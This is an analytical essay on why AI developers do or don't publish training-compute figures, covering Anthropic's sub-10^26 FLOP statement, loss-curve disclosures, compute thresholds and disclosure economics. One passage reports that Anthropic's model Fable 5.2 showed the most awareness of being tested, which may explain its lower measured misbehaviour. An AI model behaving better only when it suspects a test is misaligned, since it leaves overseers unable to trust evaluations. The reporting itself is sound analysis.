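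But Anthropic left out the training FLOP figures that would have made the boast convincing. Kaplan's post gave capability scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A company eager to show off would have put the FLOP next to each Claude score. Perhaps Anthropic judged that this would reveal too much to competitors.

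Boasting of a small figure is also risky, because many companies could raise the $100–200 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs. If that is enough to reach the frontier, an investor might ask why Anthropic has made $895 billion of spending commitments, and what will keep competitors out. Kaplan's post suggests an answer, that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. On that view, a developer needs an enormous research budget to discover how to train a good model cheaply.

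A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic wants rules that hurt other companies. McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold had kept the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's models, out of regulators' reach. His claim goes further than the public evidence, since state officials' explanation was about the level of harm. McCandlish, an Anthropic executive, also says he can't see other companies' training data, so he has little basis for knowing whether those models fell below 10^26.

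The proposal would be a strange way to hurt competitors. The Next Web lists the companies it would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The financial tests would exempt start-ups. DeepSeek's largest V4 model would also be exempt, whatever DeepSeek earns, because the 6ND formula puts it at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the proposed threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic gets strong models from less compute. If OpenAI's main models already exceed 10^26 FLOP, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would change little for OpenAI but would bring in several of Anthropic's models.

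He accepted a burden for his own company on the grounds that it is better at training models, so the remark was both a concession and a compliment. Nobody outside the industry can check that reason without FLOP totals for both companies' models.

Whatever Anthropic intended, the statement also has the legal effect of putting on record that most of the year's Claude models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, shortly before New York's law takes effect with the same threshold. But Anthropic would get the same legal benefit by staying silent, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce that a model is too small. A company trying to keep that benefit also wouldn't ask for a threshold ten times lower. Avoiding regulation is therefore the least convincing motive. The policy motive explains most of what McCandlish chose to say, and he could advertise Anthropic's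 efficiency at the same time.

### Does one disclosure prompt another?

Anthropic's disclosure came twelve days after a similar one from OpenAI. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a curve of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_D) / D

Here D is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A better model gives those tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

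According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Like a low compute figure, a steep curve suggests that a company is good at training, but without revealing how much compute the company used.

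In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gave almost the same justification that McCandlish would later use. He acknowledged that the numbers would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

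People immediately asked Anthropic to match OpenAI's disclosure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hoped other companies would follow, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Four days after the article, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and described it as "responding in kind".

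That is about as clear as evidence gets that one disclosure prompted another, at least for the loss curves. But in September, Anthropic had already published data on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Pachocki's post linked to Amodei's essay on pacing. The two companies have also talked privately about pacing, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), so they may have arranged some of this exchange.

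The evidence is weaker for McCandlish's compute statement. OpenAI had published loss but no FLOP totals, so Anthropic could have answered with a loss curve alone. Public pressure doesn't explain the extra disclosure well, because Mowshowitz and the people he quoted asked for perplexity scores. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will reply with a compute figure.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose a fairly safe thing to share, because their loss figures can't show which company is ahead. Each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and its best internal model is at 0.225. OpenAI's figures are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased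 model.

### Would a cap give developers a new reason to report low?

A cap on training compute would give developers a much stronger temptation to report a low figure than today's thresholds do. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California mostly takes on paperwork. If 10^26 were a hard limit, the developer would have to stop or delay its model, and an honest choice between two counting methods could decide whether it went ahead. A company could also stay under the limit by moving work into categories the rules leave out, such as generating synthetic data or training a teacher model.

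Efficient developers would feel this temptation least. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 6 × 10^26 a year earlier. A skilled company could therefore keep improving its models under a fixed cap without misreporting anything. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, a compute cap would favour it over its competitors. But Kaplan and McCandlish both argue against relying on the compute of a single run, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that they want rules designed to suit Anthropic.

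Pachocki proposed limits on loss instead of compute. Loss falls as models improve, so a developer near the limit would want to overstate its loss to make the model seem weaker, just as it might understate compute under a compute limit.

Kaplan thinks a developer could easily worsen its measured loss without harming the finished model. 机器之心 lists some of his examples: the developer could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of training, add a second training objective, or tolerate a mismatch between the test text and the format the model was trained on. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a worse number would hardly hurt the company. But to look weak on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than one of these training changes.

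Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to every word containing a Z and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had concealed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming, since a company might have good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

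Honest reporting wouldn't solve everything either, because loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan expects a cap on loss to push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. As preliminary evidence, he reports that misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

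Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and expect auditors to notice the worst abuses. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. A developer in that position would have a reason to hide its efficiency, because showing how much it could do with little compute would invite a tighter limit.

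Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. These evaluators could compare a reported loss or FLOP total with the company's training records.

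## Why do most leading developers publish no figure?

Leading developers usually publish no training compute figure for their models, not even a vague one like Anthropic's. When they explain why, they mostly cite competition. The strength of that reason depends on what a competitor could do with the figure.

### What a rival can learn from one number

Suppose a developer announces that its new model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a rival wants to know how much data went into it. The rival first needs the number of active parameters, which it can estimate from the model's price and speed. Models with more active parameters tend to be slower and cost more to run. If the rival compares the new model with its own and arrives at 3 × 10^11 active parameters, it can turn the 6ND formula around:

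D ≈ C / 6N = (9 × 10^25) / (6 × 3 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13

The developer seems to have trained the model on about 50 trillion tokens, or roughly 170 per active parameter. The rule of thumb is 20, so the rival may conclude that the developer accepted a higher training cost to get a model that is cheaper to run.

The parameter estimate is the weak point, because the price includes an unknown profit margin and the speed depends on the chips and on how many customers share them. If the model has half as many active parameters as estimated, the developer used 100 trillion tokens. The compute total may also include reinforcement learning. If a third of the compute went to that, the original parameter estimate implies only about 33 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

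The rival can also use benchmark scores to estimate the developer's compute efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of training compute. If the rival needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the same scores, the developer did it with less than a third as much. When the scores differ, the rival needs to know how many points a given increase in compute adds. In one comparison, Epoch AI found that accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a model six points above the trend performs as though it had about 3.2 times its actual compute. A serious rival would calculate its own rate on newer tests.

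Outsiders did this sort of arithmetic as soon as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. In the thread that backslashN started, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov revised his guesses about the Opus 4 models, which he had based partly on Anthropic's likely profit margin:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
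| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens, by multiplication | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, by 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Size of training cluster | 50,000 H100s' worth | 25,000 H100s' worth |

Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of these numbers, and the new ones may be wrong too. But an upper limit, given without naming a model, led Nesov to cut his implied estimate of the training data by almost two-thirds. He also lowered his forecast for the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. A rival with better information could presumably refine its estimates in the same way.

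### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

The same report contained a graph of loss against training compute, which OpenAI used to show that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. On the compute axis, OpenAI set GPT-4's total to 1 and gave the other models as fractions of it. Readers could see how well the prediction worked without learning any model's FLOP total. In December 2026 Kaplan also left out FLOP totals, by plotting the loss of Anthropic's models against time. A rival would most like to see loss against FLOP, because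 that curve would show how efficiently a company trains its models.

Anthropic gave a similar reason in November 2026, after it let in staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They spent eleven weeks trying to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees and examined internal data, including data on training compute.

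METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

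That list doesn't mention the training compute of individual models, so we can't tell whether Anthropic redacted any FLOP totals. Algorithmic progress is closely related, though, because a rival would try to work it out from a FLOP total and a set of test scores. METR did publish one conclusion about compute, saying it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This tells a competitor where to look for the cause, but not how much compute Anthropic used.

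*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats McCandlish's defence of the redactions, as reported by the Associated Press. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A month later he published the 10^26 statement despite the competitive disadvantage, so Anthropic evidently decides case by case what to keep secret.

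A developer's public wording sometimes hides how close a figure is to a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a document from August with a private and a public version. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than 10^26 FLOP" has the same weakness, because it is equally true of a model at 2 × 10^25 and one at 9.9 × 10^25.

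### Does safety justify secrecy?

Anthropic's phrase about accelerating other developers could refer to a commercial concern or a safety concern. Helping competitors go faster would hurt the company commercially, and it would also conflict with the company's call for the industry to slow down. Outsiders can't tell which concern matters more.

Safety can also be a reason to publish, as McCandlish and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki both argued. But the same numbers can help people with worse intentions. backslashN read McCandlish's statement as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than people had assumed. Anyone planning one could read the statement too. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which could still be 10^26 FLOP or more.

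A FLOP total alone gives a reckless developer a target but no instructions for reaching it. The evidence about algorithms and bottlenecks that METR couldn't publish would probably be far more useful to that developer. Officials choosing a compute threshold, however, need the totals and have little use for the methods. Safety is therefore a much better reason for Anthropic's redactions than for withholding FLOP totals.

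### How much would a figure harm a developer?

A proprietary cost is economists' term for the harm a firm suffers when rivals use information it discloses. The harm from disclosing a compute figure should shrink quickly as the figure ages. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the industry as a whole makes up a threefold lead in a little over seven months. A rival that sees a two-year-old figure will mostly learn about methods it has already matched or passed.

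Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for why OpenAI still doesn't seem to have published GPT-4's training compute. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could now match GPT-4 with well under a hundredth of the original total. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that total.

Newer figures can stay useful for longer than the sixfold rate suggests. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both keep training their existing base models. If so, last year's total may describe the base of a model still on sale. A series of old totals would also help rivals predict the next one. Waiting two years before publishing would reduce both problems, but leading developers don't usually do that either.

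The argument for secrecy also depends on rivals not already knowing the figure, and they can find out a good deal about a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the computing power that the five largest developers use for research and for serving customers, including what they rent. The cloud companies that rent chips to these developers know even more.

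Estimates for individual models are much less reliable, as Nesov's revision shows. Competing laboratories can probably make more accurate estimates, because they can compare a model with their own and hire people who worked on it. If their estimates are much more accurate, a developer would lose little by publishing its figure, and withholding it mainly keeps the information from the public.

### Would rounding help?

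A developer could try to limit the harm by publishing a rounded figure. How much rounding helps depends on what the developer wants to hide. In the example below, the model again took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has 3 × 10^11 active parameters, and the rival needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train an equally good model.

| What the developer publishes | Training tokens the rival infers | Developer's apparent efficiency lead |
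|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 47–53 trillion | 3.2–3.5 times |
| Between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 28–56 trillion | 3–6 times |
| Less than 10^26 FLOP | Under 56 trillion | More than 3 times |
| 10^26 FLOP, to the nearest power of ten | 18–176 trillion | 0.9–9.5 times |

Rounding the compute figure to one digit hides almost nothing from a rival, whose guess about active parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A few percent of extra uncertainty in the compute makes no difference next to that. Publishing only an upper limit hides the size of the dataset fairly well, but the rival still learns that someone has trained a model as good as its own with less than a third of the compute it used.

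The best argument against publishing even a rounded figure is that almost any honest figure will reveal a large lead. A rival doesn't learn how the developer gained the lead, but it does learn that a better method exists, and it can put more researchers on the problem with some confidence that they will find something.

To hide a threefold lead, a developer would have to round its compute figure to the nearest power of ten. But a rounded figure of 10^26 FLOP could mean anything from 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so readers couldn't tell whether the model is above California's threshold and therefore whether the law applies.

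An inefficient developer has just as much reason to withhold its figure. If the rival in this example published its 3 × 10^26 FLOP, investors and potential recruits could see that it needed more than three times the compute for the same result. It could truthfully cite competitive reasons for its silence, as the efficient developer would.

### Other reasons to stay silent

Developers may also hesitate to publish a figure because people disagree about how to count training compute. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, so the choice of method barely mattered. Developers now use much more compute in other stages than they did then. If Larkspur published a figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a critic who included the compute used to generate its synthetic data could accuse it of understating the total.

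A company that is unsure what to count could follow the European Commission's method, or add a sentence saying what it had counted, as McCandlish did. Uncertainty about counting justifies a caveat, but it doesn't explain why a developer would publish no figure.

Legal caution is a better explanation, at least near a threshold. A company that announces 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives California's Attorney General a reason to ask how it reached that number. If one of its models later causes a disaster, or its shares fall, plaintiffs can quote the figure in court. If the company publishes nothing, they have to obtain its records first. Developers don't seem to have given this reason in public, but doing so would attract the attention they wanted to avoid.

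Publishing a figure carries less legal risk when the model is well above the threshold. A developer that files a transparency report under SB 53 for a model has more or less acknowledged that the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and its duties are the same whether the total is 3 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26.

Fear of criticism over energy use is a weaker explanation, because a company with that fear would have more reason to stop advertising its power capacity than to withhold its training compute. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 62 million H100 hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run uses roughly 88 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 8,000 American homes use in a year. That figure could draw criticism, but the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI has advertised would use the same amount in less than two days at full power.

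Developers may stay silent simply because nobody rewards them for publishing. Customers choose models for their quality and price, investors can look at spending, and no major law requires developers to tell the public how many FLOP they used. Publishing mostly benefits researchers, policymakers and rivals, so even a small risk of harm is enough to keep a company silent, especially if its competitors would share nothing in return. This would also explain why developers don't release old figures that can no longer do them much damage.

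### What the rules let developers keep private

Developers must document their training compute for EU officials, but they don't have to give that information to companies building products on their models. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes with a standard documentation form.

The form has two entries for training compute. One needs only the order of magnitude, such as 10^25 FLOP. The other, for the Commission's AI Office, needs a more exact figure, such as 2.4 × 10^25. With the Commission's 30% error margin, the true value behind that second figure could be from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, so the extra digit adds less information than it seems to.

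Officials have to keep the compute entries confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of what they document, but doesn't require it. A developer worried about rivals can therefore comply fully without revealing its compute to them, provided that officials don't leak the entries.

Under California's SB 53, developers may redact the documents they must publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

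METR's agreement with Anthropic worked in a similar way, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A developer in California could easily have the same problem, and the statute would let it say less.

The redaction rule hardly matters for training compute, because the published documents don't have to include a compute figure. A developer can leave the figure out without explaining why, while redacting it would show readers that it exists and require the company to justify hiding it. This is a little odd, since the law's findings list competition among the things that greater transparency can advance.

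### Shares instead of totals

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measurements to help the public follow AI development: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's explanation that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore matter in an agreement to slow down.

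The allocation figures are shares of R&D compute, with no totals, so they don't help a rival estimate any model's training compute. For 13–20 July, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives about 6% for safety work and about 12% for AI-driven research and development. Because these figures cover only about a week, a large training run at the time could have made the safety share unusually small.

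Outsiders can roughly estimate the dollar value of the safety share. If between a quarter and half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion went on R&D, and the week in July was typical, safety work received compute worth about $150–300 million in the quarter. The range is wide mostly because outsiders don't know the total to which the 6% applies.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these measurements. Until evaluators do so, the public has only Anthropic's word for the 6% figure.

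A more ambitious proposal from November also uses shares. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its work in GPU-hours, along with details such as the chip type and the model involved. The public would see percentages. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 20% for one that is. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

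Percentages protect trade secrets fairly well, but they can make a slowdown look more lasting than it is. If a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and then expands its total compute 3.3-fold, it will be using as much compute for that research as before. If its compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, it would reach that point in about ten months, while still reporting 20%.

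## What should we expect when these pressures meet?

Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a company has information that outsiders want and must decide how much to share. In the simplest version of the theory, nearly every company shares all of it. Leading AI developers mostly publish nothing about their training compute, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must fail for them. The assumptions that fail affect who we should expect to publish figures, whether those figures are likely to look high or low, and how exact they are likely to be.

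### Why silence shouldn't work

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in a closed box. The seller can't lie but is allowed to say nothing. A sensible buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller might as well state the true number.

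The argument economists call unravelling also applies to compute. Suppose developers are spread evenly along a scale from 0 for the least compute to 1 for the most, and investors pay more for a developer with more. If nobody publishes their compute, investors value everyone at the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The average of the rest then falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the least compute has no reason to publish.

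Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who can be as vague as he likes but never say anything false. The theory depends on several assumptions, and some fit compute much better than others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for training compute? |
|---|---|
| The developer knows its figure, and readers know that it does | Mostly, although people disagree about what to count |
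| The developer can't publish a false figure | Partly. Outsiders can check much of the sum for an open-weight model, but not for a closed one |
| Publishing costs nothing | No, because rivals can learn from the figure |
| All readers prefer a higher figure | No. Investors may, but regulators and export officials don't |
| Readers notice a missing figure and assume the worst | Apparently not |

The evidence for the last answer is thin. Anthropic says that before December 2026, people tended to overestimate the compute behind Claude models. They evidently hadn't taken the company's silence as a sign of small training runs, as buyers in Grossman's model would have. But these estimates came from forecasters rather than buyers, and investors could judge Anthropic by its revenue without knowing any model's training compute.

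Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer can describe a training run by its FLOP, cost, GPU-hours, number of chips or ratio to the previous model, but a headline can fit perhaps one of these. Milgrom's buyer would suspect that the other measures were less flattering.

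### Adding a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed that managers can keep withholding information if disclosing it has a cost. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, explains that a manager releases only news that is above a certain threshold. For AI developers, the obvious cost is revealing proprietary information to competitors.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford, gives the condition that determines the threshold T when disclosure costs c:

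T − c = E[x | x < T]

The left side is what a developer at the threshold gets by publishing, its true value minus the cost c. The right side is what it gets by staying silent, the average value of developers below the threshold. When developers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c.

If c is 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent and the rest publish. Investors value each silent developer at 0.2, which is also what a developer at exactly 0.4 would be left with if it published. If c is 0.5, nobody publishes, because even the developer with the most compute would be left with 0.5, the same as if it stayed silent.

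Developers as a group lose by publishing. If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.2, their average payoff is 0.38, compared with 0.5 if none published. Publishing only moves investors' money from silent developers to those that publish, and the 60% that publish bear the cost. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. AI developers would therefore have good reason to favor an industry habit of silence, even without agreeing to one, although the public may benefit from what rivals learn when developers publish.

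When silence is common, individual developers can also hide more easily. Smith covers a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which disclosure is free, but some managers have no information or can't prove what they have. Investors can't distinguish these managers from those hiding bad news. If a fifth of developers can't publish a credible figure, whatever their compute, others with compute below 0.31 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. If half can't, the cutoff rises to 0.41. AI companies know roughly how much compute they used, but those with closed models may struggle to prove it.

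Two further results suggest when more developers should disclose their compute. Zhu notes that the proprietary cost, c, could fall over time. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.1 as a model aged, the disclosure threshold would fall from 1 to 0.2, and most developers would eventually publish their old figures. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold is also lower when the information is more precise, because withholding it then does the firm more harm. An agreed method of counting FLOP might therefore lead some developers to publish even if no law required it.

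In Verrecchia's original model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount. That's unrealistic for compute, because a developer with a much better training method has more to lose from disclosure than one using methods that everyone knows. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) allows the cost to rise with how much a company knows that investors don't. If compute works like this, the figures outsiders would learn the most from are also the most costly to publish.

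Smith also asks whether news that is good for a company is good or bad for its competitors. News of an enormous data centre makes the company look strong and may discourage competitors, so the company has two reasons to announce it. News that a small training run produced an excellent model also makes the company look strong, but it helps competitors by pointing to a better method. This could explain why a developer publicises the power capacity of its data centres but not its training compute.

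### Adding readers who dislike high figures

Suppose investors still reward a developer by 1 for each unit of compute they believe it has, but officials and critics impose a penalty of 0.5 per unit, so the net reward, w, is 0.5. A developer with compute T gets wT − c by publishing and wT/2 by staying silent. At the threshold these are equal, so T = 2c/w. With c at 0.2, every developer with less than 0.8 units of compute stays silent.

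If the penalty is 1.5, the net reward is −0.5 and developers want to appear to use little compute. Now those with the least compute publish, and those above some level t stay silent. The silent developers' compute averages (1 + t)/2. Setting −0.5t − 0.2 equal to −0.5(1 + t)/2 gives t = 0.2, so only developers with compute below 0.2 publish.

| Penalty per unit | Net reward per unit | Who publishes when c = 0.2 |
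|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Those above 0.4 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Those above 0.8 (20%) |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to −0.4 | Nobody |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Those below 0.2 (20%) |
| 2 | −1 | Those below 0.6 (60%) |

Opposed pressures therefore lead developers to publish no figure, rather than one between what investors and officials would like to hear. This result also depends on developers having some reason for secrecy. If publishing did them no harm, even a tiny net reward in either direction would restart the unravelling. Conflict between audiences reduces the benefit of publishing until the modest harm of revealing information to competitors outweighs it.

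This makes silence hard to interpret. Developers below 0.8 stay silent when the net reward is 0.5 and the cost is 0.2, but also when the net reward is 1 and the cost is 0.4. Someone who saw only which developers published couldn't tell whether the others mainly feared regulators or rivals.

A legal threshold doesn't penalise each unit of compute equally, though. Suppose publishing is free and investors pay 1 per unit, but officials start an investigation that costs a developer 0.6 if they believe its compute is above 0.7. In one equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour), only developers between about 0.47 and 0.7 publish. Those below and above that range stay silent, and their average compute is about 0.47, so investors pay each of them that amount. A developer at 0.3 would get only 0.3 by publishing, and one at 0.95 would be left with 0.35 after the investigation,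 so both do better by staying silent. Officials don't investigate the silent group because its average is below 0.7.

Smith reports that Alfred Wagenhofer found equilibria of this kind in 1990, in which firms disclose only moderate values. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in my numerical example, so the outcome depends partly on how people interpret a developer's silence. But published figures could bunch just below a legal threshold even if no developer had changed a training run to stay under it.

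### When nobody can check

The analysis so far has assumed that every published figure is true. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check or punish. A developer that always wants to look bigger can't tell investors anything useful with such statements. If claiming a large training run raised more money than claiming a small one, every developer would claim a large one, and investors would learn to ignore the claim.

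A developer's compute claim can convey some information if the developer wants to exaggerate only a little. That is plausible, because a greatly inflated claim would make its model look badly trained. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this situation in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth.

Suppose training compute is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a developer wants investors to believe it used 0.1 more than it did. It can't credibly give an exact figure. If it used 0.3, it would say 0.4, investors would learn to subtract 0.1, and it would then have to say 0.5. But investors can believe it if it can only say "small", meaning 0 to 0.3, or "large", meaning 0.3 to 1. They take these to mean 0.15 and 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A developer that used 0.2 wants them to believe 0.3. "Small" is 0.15 below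 that, but "large" exaggerates too much, at 0.35 above it, so the developer says "small", which is true.

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05, it could credibly use three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. At 0.25 or more, it couldn't credibly communicate anything. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* that the ranges get wider in the direction of the exaggeration, so a firm that wants to look good is more precise about bad results than good ones.

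The pattern reverses for a developer that wants to look smaller. With a bias of 0.1, "small" would cover everything from 0 to 0.7. Anthropic's "less than 10^26 FLOP" also covers a wide range at the low end, but a company protecting trade secrets could choose the same words, and Anthropic could have faced legal consequences for misleading investors.

### Talking to investors and officials at once

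A public statement to two audiences can be believable even when neither would believe it in private. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Either audience alone would expect a lie, but because the firm wants to mislead them in opposite directions, it can be honest when both are listening.

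Larkspur is in a similar position if it wants investors to think its training run was large and officials to think it was small. Suppose convincing investors that the run was large is worth 3 to Larkspur if it really was, because Larkspur then has a bigger cluster to finance, but only 1 if it was small. In either case, Larkspur loses 2 if officials think the run was large. If the run was large, Larkspur gains 1 overall by convincing everyone that it was. If the run was small, claiming it was large would gain 1 from investors and lose 2 from officials. Larkspur therefore tells the truth in both cases.

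If investors' belief were worth 3 in both cases, Larkspur would say "large" whatever the truth, and nobody would learn anything. For its claim to be informative, the audiences must give Larkspur opposite incentives, and which audience matters more must depend on the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call it "mutual discipline" when having both audiences keeps the company honest. They call it "subversion" when an extra listener destroys communication that would have worked in private. For example, a company could be honest with investors in private, but not when a rival is also listening, because it cares more about misleading the rival.

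Smith describes a related 1994 model by Frank Gigler. A company must sell shares, so it wants to report high demand for its product, but that would encourage a competitor to produce more. It can't credibly tell either audience anything useful in private. Its public statements can be informative, but only as ranges. Such communication is possible if the company needs an intermediate amount of money. An AI company that needs almost no outside money, or needs it desperately, might therefore be harder to believe.

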